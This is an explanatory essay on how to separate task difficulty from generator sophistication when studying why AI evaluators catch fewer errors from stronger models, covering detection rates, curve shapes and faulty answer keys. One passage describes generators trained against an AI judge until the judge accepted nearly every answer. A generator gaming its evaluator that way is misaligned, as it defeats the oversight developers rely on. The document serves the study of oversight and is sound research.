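# Separating task difficulty from model sophistication in studies of evaluator accuracy

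## Why a raw fall in evaluator accuracy has several possible causes

An evaluator (also called a "verifier" or "judge" in papers) is a person or AI system that judges whether the output of an AI model, the generator, is correct. Evaluator accuracy is the share of these judgments that are right. AI developers rely on such judgments to score answers during training, to filter what reaches users and to check work that has no answer key. Studies have repeatedly found that evaluators catch a smaller share of errors when the generator is a better model.

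Evaluator accuracy may fall because better models make errors that are harder to see, in which case checking weakens as models improve. But people also give better models harder tasks, and errors on hard tasks may be harder to see whichever model makes them. The evaluator would then need more time or expertise on those tasks, regardless of the model. Some measures of accuracy also change with the share of correct outputs, even if the evaluator judges exactly as before.

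### Measuring an evaluator

Take 100 outputs, 60 of them correct, and suppose an evaluator judges them as follows.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect outputs | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The acceptance rate, or true positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 54/60 or 0.90. The detection rate, or true negative rate, is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 24/40 or 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.75. An evaluator that flips a coin or accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use these three measures for 15 language models that judge one another's answers.

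Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is 78% in the table. It equals pA + (1 − p)D, where p is the share of outputs that are correct, A is the acceptance rate and D is the detection rate. Overall accuracy therefore depends partly on p, which varies with the generator and its tasks. If a better generator gets 90 of the 100 right, and the evaluator accepts correct outputs at the same rate as before but catches only 3 of the 10 errors, overall accuracy rises to 84% even though the detection rate has halved. If the evaluator's acceptance and detection rates stay the same but the tasks are so hard that the generator gets only 20 right, overall accuracy falls to 66%.

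Balanced accuracy does not depend on p, but it averages two rates, acceptance and detection, that respond differently to problem difficulty and generator strength. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that acceptance rises steadily as problems get easier, whereas a stronger generator mostly lowers detection and raises acceptance only a little. A gain in one rate can therefore hide a loss in the other, and the average alone does not show which rate changed. Readers who want to know whether evaluators miss errors need the detection rate.

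### The confound as a causal diagram

A simple causal model has four variables: task difficulty, generator capability (how well the model solves tasks overall), the output, and the evaluator's judgment. Difficulty affects the output, since harder tasks more often produce wrong answers and perhaps different kinds of wrong answers. It also affects the judgment directly, because an evaluator that cannot solve the problem has little to compare the output with. Capability affects both the output and the difficulty of the tasks, as people give stronger models harder work and benchmark designers retire tests that models have mastered. The output, in turn, affects the judgment. Greater capability can therefore make evaluators detect fewer errors because it changes the output, or only because stronger models are given harder tasks.

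There is some direct evidence that task difficulty impairs an evaluator's judgment, apart from any effect on the outputs being judged. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning GPT-4o wrote when it wrongly rejected correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained a mistake in a solution GPT-4o had produced itself to use as a reference.

A more deliberate test comes from Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark where models must choose software tools and call them in the right order. The researchers rewrote each request to make it more ambiguous and left the underlying task and its reference solution alone. Agreement between six AI judges and a rule-based scorer fell as ambiguity rose, and fell 1.5 times as fast when the judges could not see the reference solution. The generators read the vaguer requests too, so their outputs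 changed along with the judging, and the overall fall mixes the two arrows. Agreement here is also closer to overall accuracy than to detection, which leaves room for a change in the share of correct outputs. The comparison with and without a reference is the more useful part: the judges scored the same outputs both times, so the extra loss without a reference points to the judges' own trouble with the task. (The hardest tier deserves most trust. Validation confirmed the step from medium to hard for 93.9% of records, but the step from easy to medium unanimously for only 58.1%.)

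To separate the generator's effect from that of task difficulty, a study would need to measure how the detection rate changes when the generator changes and the task does not. Let D(g, t) be the probability that the evaluator rejects generator g's output on task t, given that the output is wrong. The effect of swapping a weak model for a strong one is the average of D(strong, t) − D(weak, t) over a fixed set of tasks. This difference is defined only for tasks that both models sometimes get wrong.

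Giving a weaker and a stronger model the same tasks does not by itself separate the effect of capability from the effect of task difficulty. Detection is measured only on wrong outputs, and difficulty and capability together determine which outputs are wrong. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard tasks, even if nobody chose harder tasks for it.

### The same totals from three different causes

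Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of errors on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, regardless of which model made them. Two models attempt the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. The weak model errs on 50 easy and 90 hard tasks, and the strong model errs on 5 easy and 50 hard tasks. The evaluator catches 54% of the weak model's errors (40 + 36 = 76 of 140) and 44% of the strong model's (4 + 20 = 24 of 55). The detection rate is lower for the strong model only because a larger share of its errors are on hard tasks, 91% compared with 64% for the weak model.

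The second row below gives one set of counts in which the strong model's errors really are better hidden and difficulty hardly affects the evaluator. In the third row, the strong model's errors are *easier* to catch at both levels of difficulty. The totals are the same in every row.

| What drives detection | Weak model, easy | Weak model, hard | Weak model, all | Strong model, easy | Strong model, hard | Strong model, all |
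|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone | 40 of 50 (80%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 76 of 140 (54%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 24 of 55 (44%) |
| Almost only the model | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 90 (54%) | 76 of 140 (54%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 24 of 55 (44%) |
| Difficulty, with the strong model's errors easier to catch | 45 of 50 (90%) | 31 of 90 (34%) | 76 of 140 (54%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 24 of 55 (44%) |

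Someone who sees only the two "all" columns cannot tell these cases apart, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. The columns for easy and hard tasks distinguish them, although in practice five errors on easy tasks would give a very rough estimate. Two difficulty levels may also be too coarse, because some "hard" tasks are harder than others and the strong model's errors will cluster in the harder ones.

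Comparing generators on the same problems avoids differences in task mix. Zhou, Xu and colleagues kept only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer, then drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so that every problem counted equally for every model. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as evaluator detected 68% of errors by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 17% of errors by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The task mix cannot explain a drop of that size, though faulty answer keys could contribute to it. The result applies only to problems that even the strong models sometimes get wrong.

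How often real data resemble the first row is less clear than the arithmetic might suggest. In that study, detection had no consistent relation to difficulty for most evaluators, but it did improve on easier problems for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. However, those rates pool the errors of all generators, and weak models make a disproportionate share of the errors on easy problems. The confound can therefore also run the other way, with an apparent effect of difficulty coming from which models made the errors.

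### Ways to measure difficulty

Researchers can compare models on identical tasks without a scale of difficulty, but they need one when the models have worked on different tasks or when they want to know whether a model's effect on detection grows as tasks get harder.

The simplest measure of difficulty is the solver pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran each of their 15 models on every problem 64 times and averaged the results. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of solvers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a solver of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. If every solver attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks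 the questions just as the pass rate does. It is useful when strong solvers have attempted one set of questions and weak solvers another, because a question's raw pass rate then depends on who attempted it as well as how hard it is.

Another approach estimates difficulty from human-based measures, such as the school grade of a question, an expert's rating or the number of steps in the solution. These measures are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six test sets and compared the difficulty ranking with several such measures. Most rank correlations were weak, absent or negative (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The highest were 0.56, for answer length on the MATH competition problems, and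 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on the GSM8K school problems. On MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty.

The disagreement is real, but that comparison uses proxies for human difficulty, such as grade level, which doesn't show how many people fail. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses difficulty values from tests on real students, including more than 300 medical students for each question from the US medical licensing exam. These values had correlations with a Rasch difficulty ranking from 21 models of 0.13 for the medical questions, about 0.3 for two sets of English reading questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

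Some of that gap may come from the pool of models. On three quarters of the medical questions, at least nine in ten models answered correctly, so the models' results barely distinguish one question from the next. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates become unreliable when solvers are too much alike, especially for easy questions. So I would not read the 0.13 as a pure measure of disagreement.

 

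*RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between difficulty estimates from 35 models and ratings of mathematics problems on a human scale. This is similar to the higher of Li and colleagues' figures.

Researchers can also base a difficulty scale on what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics, for logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and so on, each running from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. A question's ratings don't change when new models appear. However, the ratings depend on an AI rater, and each question gets 18 of them, when a single number would be more useful in a study of evaluators.

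Stability matters because a difficulty scale built from the tested models is partly circular. If 3 of 10 older models solve a task, its pass rate is 30% and it counts as hard. Adding 10 newer models that all solve it raises the pass rate to 65%, though the task has not changed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call item response theory "populational" for this reason. The circularity is stronger within a single study such as *Variation in Verification*, where every model is a generator, an evaluator and a member of the pool that defines difficulty. When a model cannot solve a problem, it lowers the problem's pass rate and also tends to reject correct answers to it, so part of the link between difficulty and acceptance comes from using the same models to measure both. One model in fifteen adds little to this link, but models that fail on the same problems add more. Using a separate pool of solvers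 avoids most of this. Kordi and colleagues give some reason to think it would work, because their scale also ordered the tasks correctly for Qwen3 models that were not used to build it.

If difficulty is defined by how often evaluators go wrong, well-hidden errors make a task count as "hard", and adjusting for difficulty removes the effect under study. Difficulty in this sense can also differ between human and AI evaluators. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that human and AI judges can agree about the quality of outputs and still struggle with different cases. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI scoring of short answers, agreement among human raters did not reliably predict how well AI scorers did. An adjustment that works for human evaluators may therefore fail to remove the effect of task difficulty for AI evaluators.

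### Capability and sophistication

A model's capability is how many tasks it solves, while its sophistication is how coherent its wrong outputs are and how free they are of slips that reveal the error. The two usually rise together. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 incorrect answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. In the cases they examined, a strong model would overlook something early and then reason consistently from the oversight, whereas a weak model would contradict itself.

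Presentation can also improve without any change in capability. For example, further training might teach the generator in the first table, which gets 60 of 100 tasks right, to write cleaner arguments without solving any more tasks. If the evaluator then catches 12 of its 40 errors instead of 24, detection falls from 0.60 to 0.30 even though capability is unchanged. Pass rates alone would not explain this drop, and comparing models of different capability would not show whether better problem-solving or better presentation caused it.

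Sophistication is hard to measure. If it means "errors that evaluators miss", then the claim that it lowers detection is true by definition. Counting contradictions and slips is better, but an AI model does the counting, and it may overlook the same things as the evaluators. In the benchmark from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an automated check by GPT-4o scored two versions of the same items as equally subtle, one with material from GPT-4o and the other with material from a Claude model. Yet every AI judge tested did worse on the Claude version, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40.

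## Smooth decline, threshold and collapse as shapes in data

A study can isolate the generator's effect on the detection rate without showing how that effect grows as models improve. Detection could decline gradually, start to decline faster past some point, or drop suddenly to the level of guessing. Each pattern calls for a different forecast, and a few data points are often not enough to distinguish them.

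### Three formulas for the detection rate

Let x be the capability gap, the generator's capability minus the evaluator's on a common scale such as the Rasch scale. When x is negative the evaluator is the more capable of the two, and at x = 0 they are equal. The detection rate D(x) could then follow one of these formulas:

- Logistic curve: D(x) = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(k(x − m))). The rate falls from a ceiling u to a floor c and is halfway between them at x = m. A larger k makes the fall steeper.
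- Line with a kink: D(x) = a − bx up to a threshold τ, and D(x) = a − bτ − b′(x − τ) beyond it, where b′ is larger than b. The rate does not jump at τ, but it falls faster from there on.
- Step down to chance: D(x) = h below τ, and D(x) = c from τ onwards.

The chance detection rate, c, depends on how often the evaluator accepts outputs and is not always 0.5. An evaluator that cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones rejects both equally often, so its detection rate is one minus its acceptance rate. If it accepts 90% of correct outputs, c is 0.10.

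The table gives an invented example of each shape, with the midpoint or threshold at x = 0. (The parameters are u = 0.90, c = 0.10 and k = 2 for the logistic curve, a = 0.80, b = 0.04 and b′ = 0.34 for the kinked line, and h = 0.85 and c = 0.10 for the step.)

| Capability gap x | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
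| Line with a kink | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Step down to chance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Around the point of equality, the logistic curve falls quickly but at the same rate on both sides. The kinked line barely moves between −0.1 and 0.1, so the change is visible only beyond 0.1. The step makes its whole drop at a single point. The change may not come at x = 0, though. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, and in that case the evaluator might still accurately judge a generator well above its own level.

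Suppose that all of today's generators are at x = −2 or −1. The three shapes differ there by at most five percentage points, which is about one standard error in a study with 50 wrong outputs per generator. At x = 1 the detection rate would be 0.20, 0.46 or 0.10, depending on the shape, but a straight line through today's points predicts more than 0.60 in all three cases. If new models arrived in small increments, a logistic decline would give someone who relies on the evaluator some warning, but a step would give none even then, because the last measurement before it would look as good as the first.

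Some studies assume a logistic shape. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rates models with the Elo formula from chess, in which an overseer beats an opponent rated g points higher with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)). This probability is 0.50 when the ratings are equal and 0.09 when the gap is 400 points. Any threshold in such a study must come from how these ratings relate to general capability, which Engels and colleagues model with a plateau, a slope and a second plateau.

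### How a gradual cause can look like a collapse

Suppose an evaluator must follow 20 steps of reasoning to reach the error, and follows each step with probability q. If the steps are independent, it follows all 20 with probability q^20, which is 0.82, 0.36 and 0.12 for q = 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. Across this range, the probability of following a single step falls by nine percentage points, while the probability of following all 20 falls by 70. If a study used three generators, one at each value of q, a plot of detection would look like a collapse.

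If the evaluator follows each step with independent probability q = 0.95, it has a 77% chance of reaching an error at step 5 but only a 13% chance of reaching one at step 40. A generator that writes longer solutions can therefore lower detection sharply even if no single step becomes harder to follow. This result depends on the independence assumption. If the evaluator instead follows 95% of outputs from start to finish and fails at the first step in the rest, its chance of reaching the error stays at 95% however long the outputs are.

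A yes-or-no verdict can also turn a gradual decline in scores into a collapse in the detection rate. Suppose an AI evaluator scores each output for how likely it is to be wrong and rejects it if the score exceeds 0.5. As generators improve, the average score for wrong outputs falls gradually from 0.60 to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the detection rate falls from 98% to 2%. The collapse is real for anyone who acts on the verdicts, because the errors get through, but someone tracking the underlying scores would have seen it coming.

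### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about the same problem in studies of abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores on such tasks stay near chance as model size increases, then rise sharply.

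*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or part of a word) right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right, which happens with probability about p^L. The probabilities compound as in the 20-step example, but here the score rises with model size.

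Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens. The jump seen under exact-match scoring became a gradual rise, although the answers were the same. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match; the original tests were too small to pick up rare successes. Of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks trained to reconstruct images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only images with an error below a suitable cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

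The 2022 paper had already addressed part of this objection by showing that, on three text-generation tasks, the jumps remained under scores that give partial credit. That check is weaker than it looks because, in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, two such scores, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 0.05 to 0.10.

Some thresholds reappeared in later work. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four test sets, including the MMLU exam questions, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, so the curve had a kink rather than a jump. On the two exam sets they checked, the kink remained when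 they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct choice. Another multiple-choice test, RACE, showed no kink, so the answer format alone cannot have caused it. Du and colleagues suspect that task difficulty explains the difference.

Both camps had mostly looked at one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not. A series with one run per size could therefore jump from one group to the other, while the average over all runs changed much more smoothly. The split remained with continuous scores. The researchers found a similar split in 80 retrained copies of a small Qwen model on MMLU, although those copies shared most of their starting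 weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Zhao and colleagues' result is perhaps the most awkward for studies of evaluators, because these studies usually have only one generator at each level of capability. An apparent threshold between two generators could therefore be an accident of how one of them was trained. Schaeffer and colleagues said they knew of no study on whether human judgment itself has such thresholds.

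### Sudden failures inside a smooth average

The opposite can happen as well. Suppose the evaluator catches every error on task i as long as the gap is below a threshold τᵢ, and none beyond it. The detection rate over all tasks is then the share of tasks whose threshold the gap has not yet reached:

D(x) = 1 − F(x),

where F(x) is the share of thresholds at or below x. With 100 tasks whose thresholds lie evenly between −2 and 2, the average drops by 25 points per unit of capability, in a straight line. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, the average is exactly a logistic curve. A smooth average therefore does not rule out sudden failure on single tasks.

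Tasks probably differ in their thresholds partly because they differ in difficulty, so the choice of tasks helps determine the shape. If all tasks in a test are about equally hard, their thresholds will lie close together and the evaluator will appear to collapse. Mixing difficulties can also create a false threshold, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns in its chapter on apparent jumps. If researchers move from easy to hard tasks when a new generation of models comes out, a plot of detection against capability can show a step caused by the change in tasks rather than by the models.

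In the 1950s the psychologist Estes warned that many different sets of individual learning curves could produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that people and animals may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, which makes their average rise gradually. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, had enough data to examine learners individually, with 25,280 curves of 500 measurements each. Curves made of several pieces fitted better than a single smooth one, even after a correction for their greater complexity.

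There is similar evidence from the training of language models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn skills in discrete chunks, and that the smooth improvement in overall loss is the sum of many such steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in more than 110 training runs. The loss on a single token typically stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. The distribution of these drops over time was enough to reconstruct the shape of the smooth overall curve. This evidence is about learning, and evaluators' failures may not have the same structure.

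Results for single tasks could show whether a smooth average decline hides abrupt steps. If it does, then at an average detection rate of 50%, the evaluator would catch every error on half of the tasks and none on the others. If the decline is gradual on each task, it would catch about half of the errors on a typical task. Telling these apart requires several wrong outputs for each task at each level of capability. Even detailed records may not settle the question. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports an attempt to classify brain signals from single trials as ramps or steps, in which about half of the trials were classified as each.

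### Why a few capability levels cannot settle the shape

Consider four invented detection rates, each from 50 wrong outputs, next to the logistic curve and the step from the first table.

| Capability gap x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 44 | 41 | 8 | 5 |
| Observed detection rate | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Logistic curve | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Step down to chance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

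The logistic curve is within 0.04 of every observed rate, and the step is within 0.06. With 50 outputs, the standard error of each rate is between 0.04 and 0.06, so both shapes fit the data.

More outputs from the same four generators would do little to distinguish a smooth decline from a step. They could show that 0.88 and 0.82 differ, which would rule out a flat line before the step, but a step with a slight slope on either side would still fit. This logistic curve makes 80% of its descent between x = −1.1 and x = 1.1, which is almost exactly the gap in the data. As k grows, a logistic curve turns into a step, and nobody can tell the two apart if the descent is narrower than the distance between neighbouring generators. Distinguishing them requires generators inside the gap, and formal tests for a change point need them too.

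The dispute over emergent abilities had this weakness because researchers could test only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

### Floors at chance and accuracies below it

Accuracy usually levels off when it reaches chance, and a fitted curve has to allow for that. Vision researchers face the same problem when they test how faint a light people can see. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* fits a logistic curve with one parameter for false alarms and another for lapses of attention, to keep these from distorting the rest of the curve. The first parameter corresponds to the floor c in the formula above, and the second to the gap between the ceiling u and 1.

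Fitting a curve without a floor at chance can badly distort the estimated decline. Suppose balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 along a logistic curve with its midpoint at x = 0 and k = 2, so that it is 0.94 at x = −1, 0.75 at 0, 0.56 at 1 and 0.51 at 2. A logistic curve that runs down to zero must have its midpoint where accuracy is 0.5. Fitted to these points, it would put the midpoint between 1 and 2, make the decline much too gentle, and forecast accuracies far below chance for stronger generators. The floor can also produce a kink where a steady decline reaches chance and the evaluator has no more accuracy to lose. This kink is not evidence of a change in the generators.

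Low detection rates also need careful interpretation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when an AI judge approved of their answers. Late in training, the judges' detection rates ranged from 0.53 down to 0.01. One of the judges that reached 0.01 was by then accepting practically every answer, right or wrong. Such a judge has a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, so it is performing roughly at chance, even though a detection rate of 0.01 looks far worse than a coin flip.

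An evaluator is truly below chance only if it accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones. If it accepts 60% of correct and 70% of incorrect outputs, its balanced accuracy is 0.45. This could happen when the generator's errors are more persuasive than its correct work. If researchers fix the curve's floor at 0.5, they would treat such values as noise and see a plateau where accuracy is still falling. If they let the floor vary, the curve can follow the data down, but they need more levels of capability to estimate the floor.

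### Three horizontal axes

The horizontal axis in a plot of evaluator accuracy can be generator capability, evaluator capability or the amount of training against the evaluator. If accuracy declines along one of these, we can infer little about how it changes along the others.

The capability gap merges generator and evaluator capability into one number, which is only safe if pairs with the same gap behave alike. Zhou and colleagues did not need this assumption because their models all judged one another, so either capability could vary while the other stayed the same. Wang's results give some reason for caution about the gap. In two of his pairs, the judge had a similar lead over the model in training (1.76 and 1.49 on his scale, which compares the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones with the model's accuracy). But the judge lost 30% of its initial detection rate after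 14 training steps in one pair and only after 45 in the other, which had the better judge. With only 12 pairs, however, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of the gap.

The shape of a decline also depends on how models are spaced along the axis. Pass rates of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by four percentage points but by 1.65 units on the Rasch scale, about ten times the Rasch distance between 0.50 and 0.54. A decline that looks abrupt against pass rate may therefore be gentle on the Rasch scale, though a true step would remain a step on both.

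Training against an evaluator can lower its detection rate without making the generator any more capable. In one of Wang's pairs, the detection rate of a judge with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.64 to 0.22 over 100 to 150 training steps, while the generator's accuracy on new problems went from 0.61 to 0.59. The decline can be followed in a plot of detection rate against training steps, but in a plot against generator capability it appears as an almost vertical drop, which a reader who did not know about the training could easily mistake for a threshold.

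## Experiments that cross problem difficulty, generator and AI evaluator

Zhou and colleagues used a crossed design, in which every evaluator judges every generator's outputs on the same tasks. Their 15 models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

All the problems had answer keys. There were 2,347 in mathematics (from school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 in language reasoning (such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a short text). Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers drew eight of these attempts for judging, four correct and four wrong unless there were too few of either. The evaluators saw the problem and the whole solution but not the key, wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

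### What changed with difficulty and what changed with the generator

Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance was higher on easier problems and detection was lower with stronger generators. These two main patterns held in all three subjects and for nearly all evaluators. Acceptance was mostly above 0.7 even for weak generators and approached 1 for the strongest.

One example shows an evaluator missing an error on a problem it can solve. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the probability that the sum of the two primes is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then counted an odd sum as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, as evaluator, found the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, the only even prime, but otherwise reasoned coherently to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B went through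 that solution step by step and accepted it. A single case proves little, but neither the problem's difficulty nor an incorrect answer key can explain this missed error.

Error detection still declined with stronger generators when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first and use its own solution as a reference, and when they used the much larger Qwen3-235B as the evaluator on the mathematics problems. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors by stronger generators, though their detection seems to have fallen only to middling levels.

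### A threshold on the evaluator's axis

Zhou and colleagues also plotted each evaluator's balanced accuracy against its own pass rate, within bands of difficulty. On hard problems, which 10–30% of attempts solve, evaluators with higher pass rates were hardly more accurate, and in mathematics balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65. On medium problems (40–50%), balanced accuracy rose linearly with pass rate, with a correlation above 0.9. On easy problems (80–90%), it rose steadily until the evaluator's pass rate reached about 0.9, and steeply after that.

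This threshold concerns the evaluator's capability, and accuracy rises above it, so it is not evidence that accuracy drops suddenly when generators become too capable. For generators, the researchers present detection in heatmaps and describe a general shift from high to low, but they do not fit a curve that could show a sudden change.

Even on the evaluator's axis, the break may come from the pass-rate scale, since a pass rate of 0.90 is about as far from 0.99 as from 0.50 on the Rasch scale. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates close to 1 but still differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy, so the pass rate no longer measured whatever set them apart. The statistical support is also thin. A flexible curve explained 10 to 20 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did, but with only 15 evaluators, a flexible curve will fit more closely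 even if the true relation is straight.

The evidence for a plateau on hard problems is not much firmer. In one hard band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of attempts and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, and both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as evaluators. In the medium band, a model that solved 80% had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and one that solved 50% had 0.70. If balanced accuracy rose at the same rate on hard problems, Qwen3-32B's 20-point lead in solving would add only about three points, so in these examples a plateau and a linear trend differ by only that much.

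### Difficulty within a single generator

The finding that detection has no clear relation to difficulty comes from errors pooled across generators, and weak generators make a larger share of those errors on easy problems than on hard ones. Suppose an evaluator catches 70% of a weak generator's errors and 20% of a strong generator's, however hard the problem is. On a hard problem, each generator gives four wrong answers, and the evaluator catches 45% of the eight on average. On an easy problem, the weak generator still gives four wrong answers but the strong generator gives only one, so the evaluator catches 60% on average. Detection would appear to improve on easy problems even though neither generator's errors were easier to catch.

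A flat pooled trend could therefore hide a real effect in the opposite direction, with each generator's errors *harder* to catch on easy problems. This could happen if the few errors on easy problems mostly come from features that also mislead the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues plotted both rates against difficulty separately for a weak, a medium and a strong generator, with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as evaluators. Acceptance rose on easier problems in every combination, so that result does not depend on pooling. For detection, they discuss only the differences between generators. They also measured difficulty here by each generator's own pass rate, so an "easy" problem for the strong generator may be a hard one for the weak generator.

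The generator's effect, by contrast, does appear within a narrow band of difficulty. On 181 mathematics problems with average pass rates between 0.7 and 0.8, GPT-4o's detection fell sharply as generators improved, while acceptance rose modestly. The same happened in the other two subjects. Filtering therefore helps weak generators more. In mathematics, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points in this band, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o removed the answers it rejected.

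### Problems that every generator gets wrong

The main comparison of generators uses only problems that every model failed at least once, which keeps the task mix the same. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many problems remained, and adding a stronger generator would remove more and could change every figure. The errors may also differ in kind, because a strong model might have failed a problem once in 64 attempts where a weak one failed 60 times.

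The acceptance results use a different filter, which keeps problems that every model solved at least once. The two sets of results therefore come from different sets of problems, so averaging them would not give a balanced accuracy. They also don't show whether a detection rate of 0.17 is better than chance, since that depends on how often the evaluator accepts correct answers to the same problems.

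### How faulty answer keys can imitate the effect

If an answer key is wrong, a generator that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and an evaluator that accepts that answer appears to have missed an error. Better generators make fewer real errors, so these false errors make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Suppose that 2% of answer keys are faulty and that an evaluator truly detects 70% of errors and accepts 95% of correct outputs, whichever model produced them. The table shows results for 100,000 outputs from each of two generators, assuming that no wrong answer matches a faulty key.

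| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| Right outputs that a faulty key marks as wrong | 1,200 | 1,940 |
| Outputs in these two rows that the evaluator rejects | 28,060 | 2,197 |
| Measured detection rate | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Measured detection falls by 24 points even though the evaluator is exactly as good at catching errors as before. It would be 0.27 with a true error rate of 1%, and 0.18 with 0.5%. As generators approach perfection, it tends towards 0.05, the rate at which the evaluator wrongly rejects correct outputs. In a plot against generator capability, this decline could easily be mistaken for a collapse in the evaluator's ability to catch errors.

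An assumed fault rate of 2% is not extravagant. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones, which is what a faulty key should produce. Of the questions their method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, as were 3% of those it did not flag. (Some of these questions have no single defensible answer, so the figures are not purely for wrong keys.)

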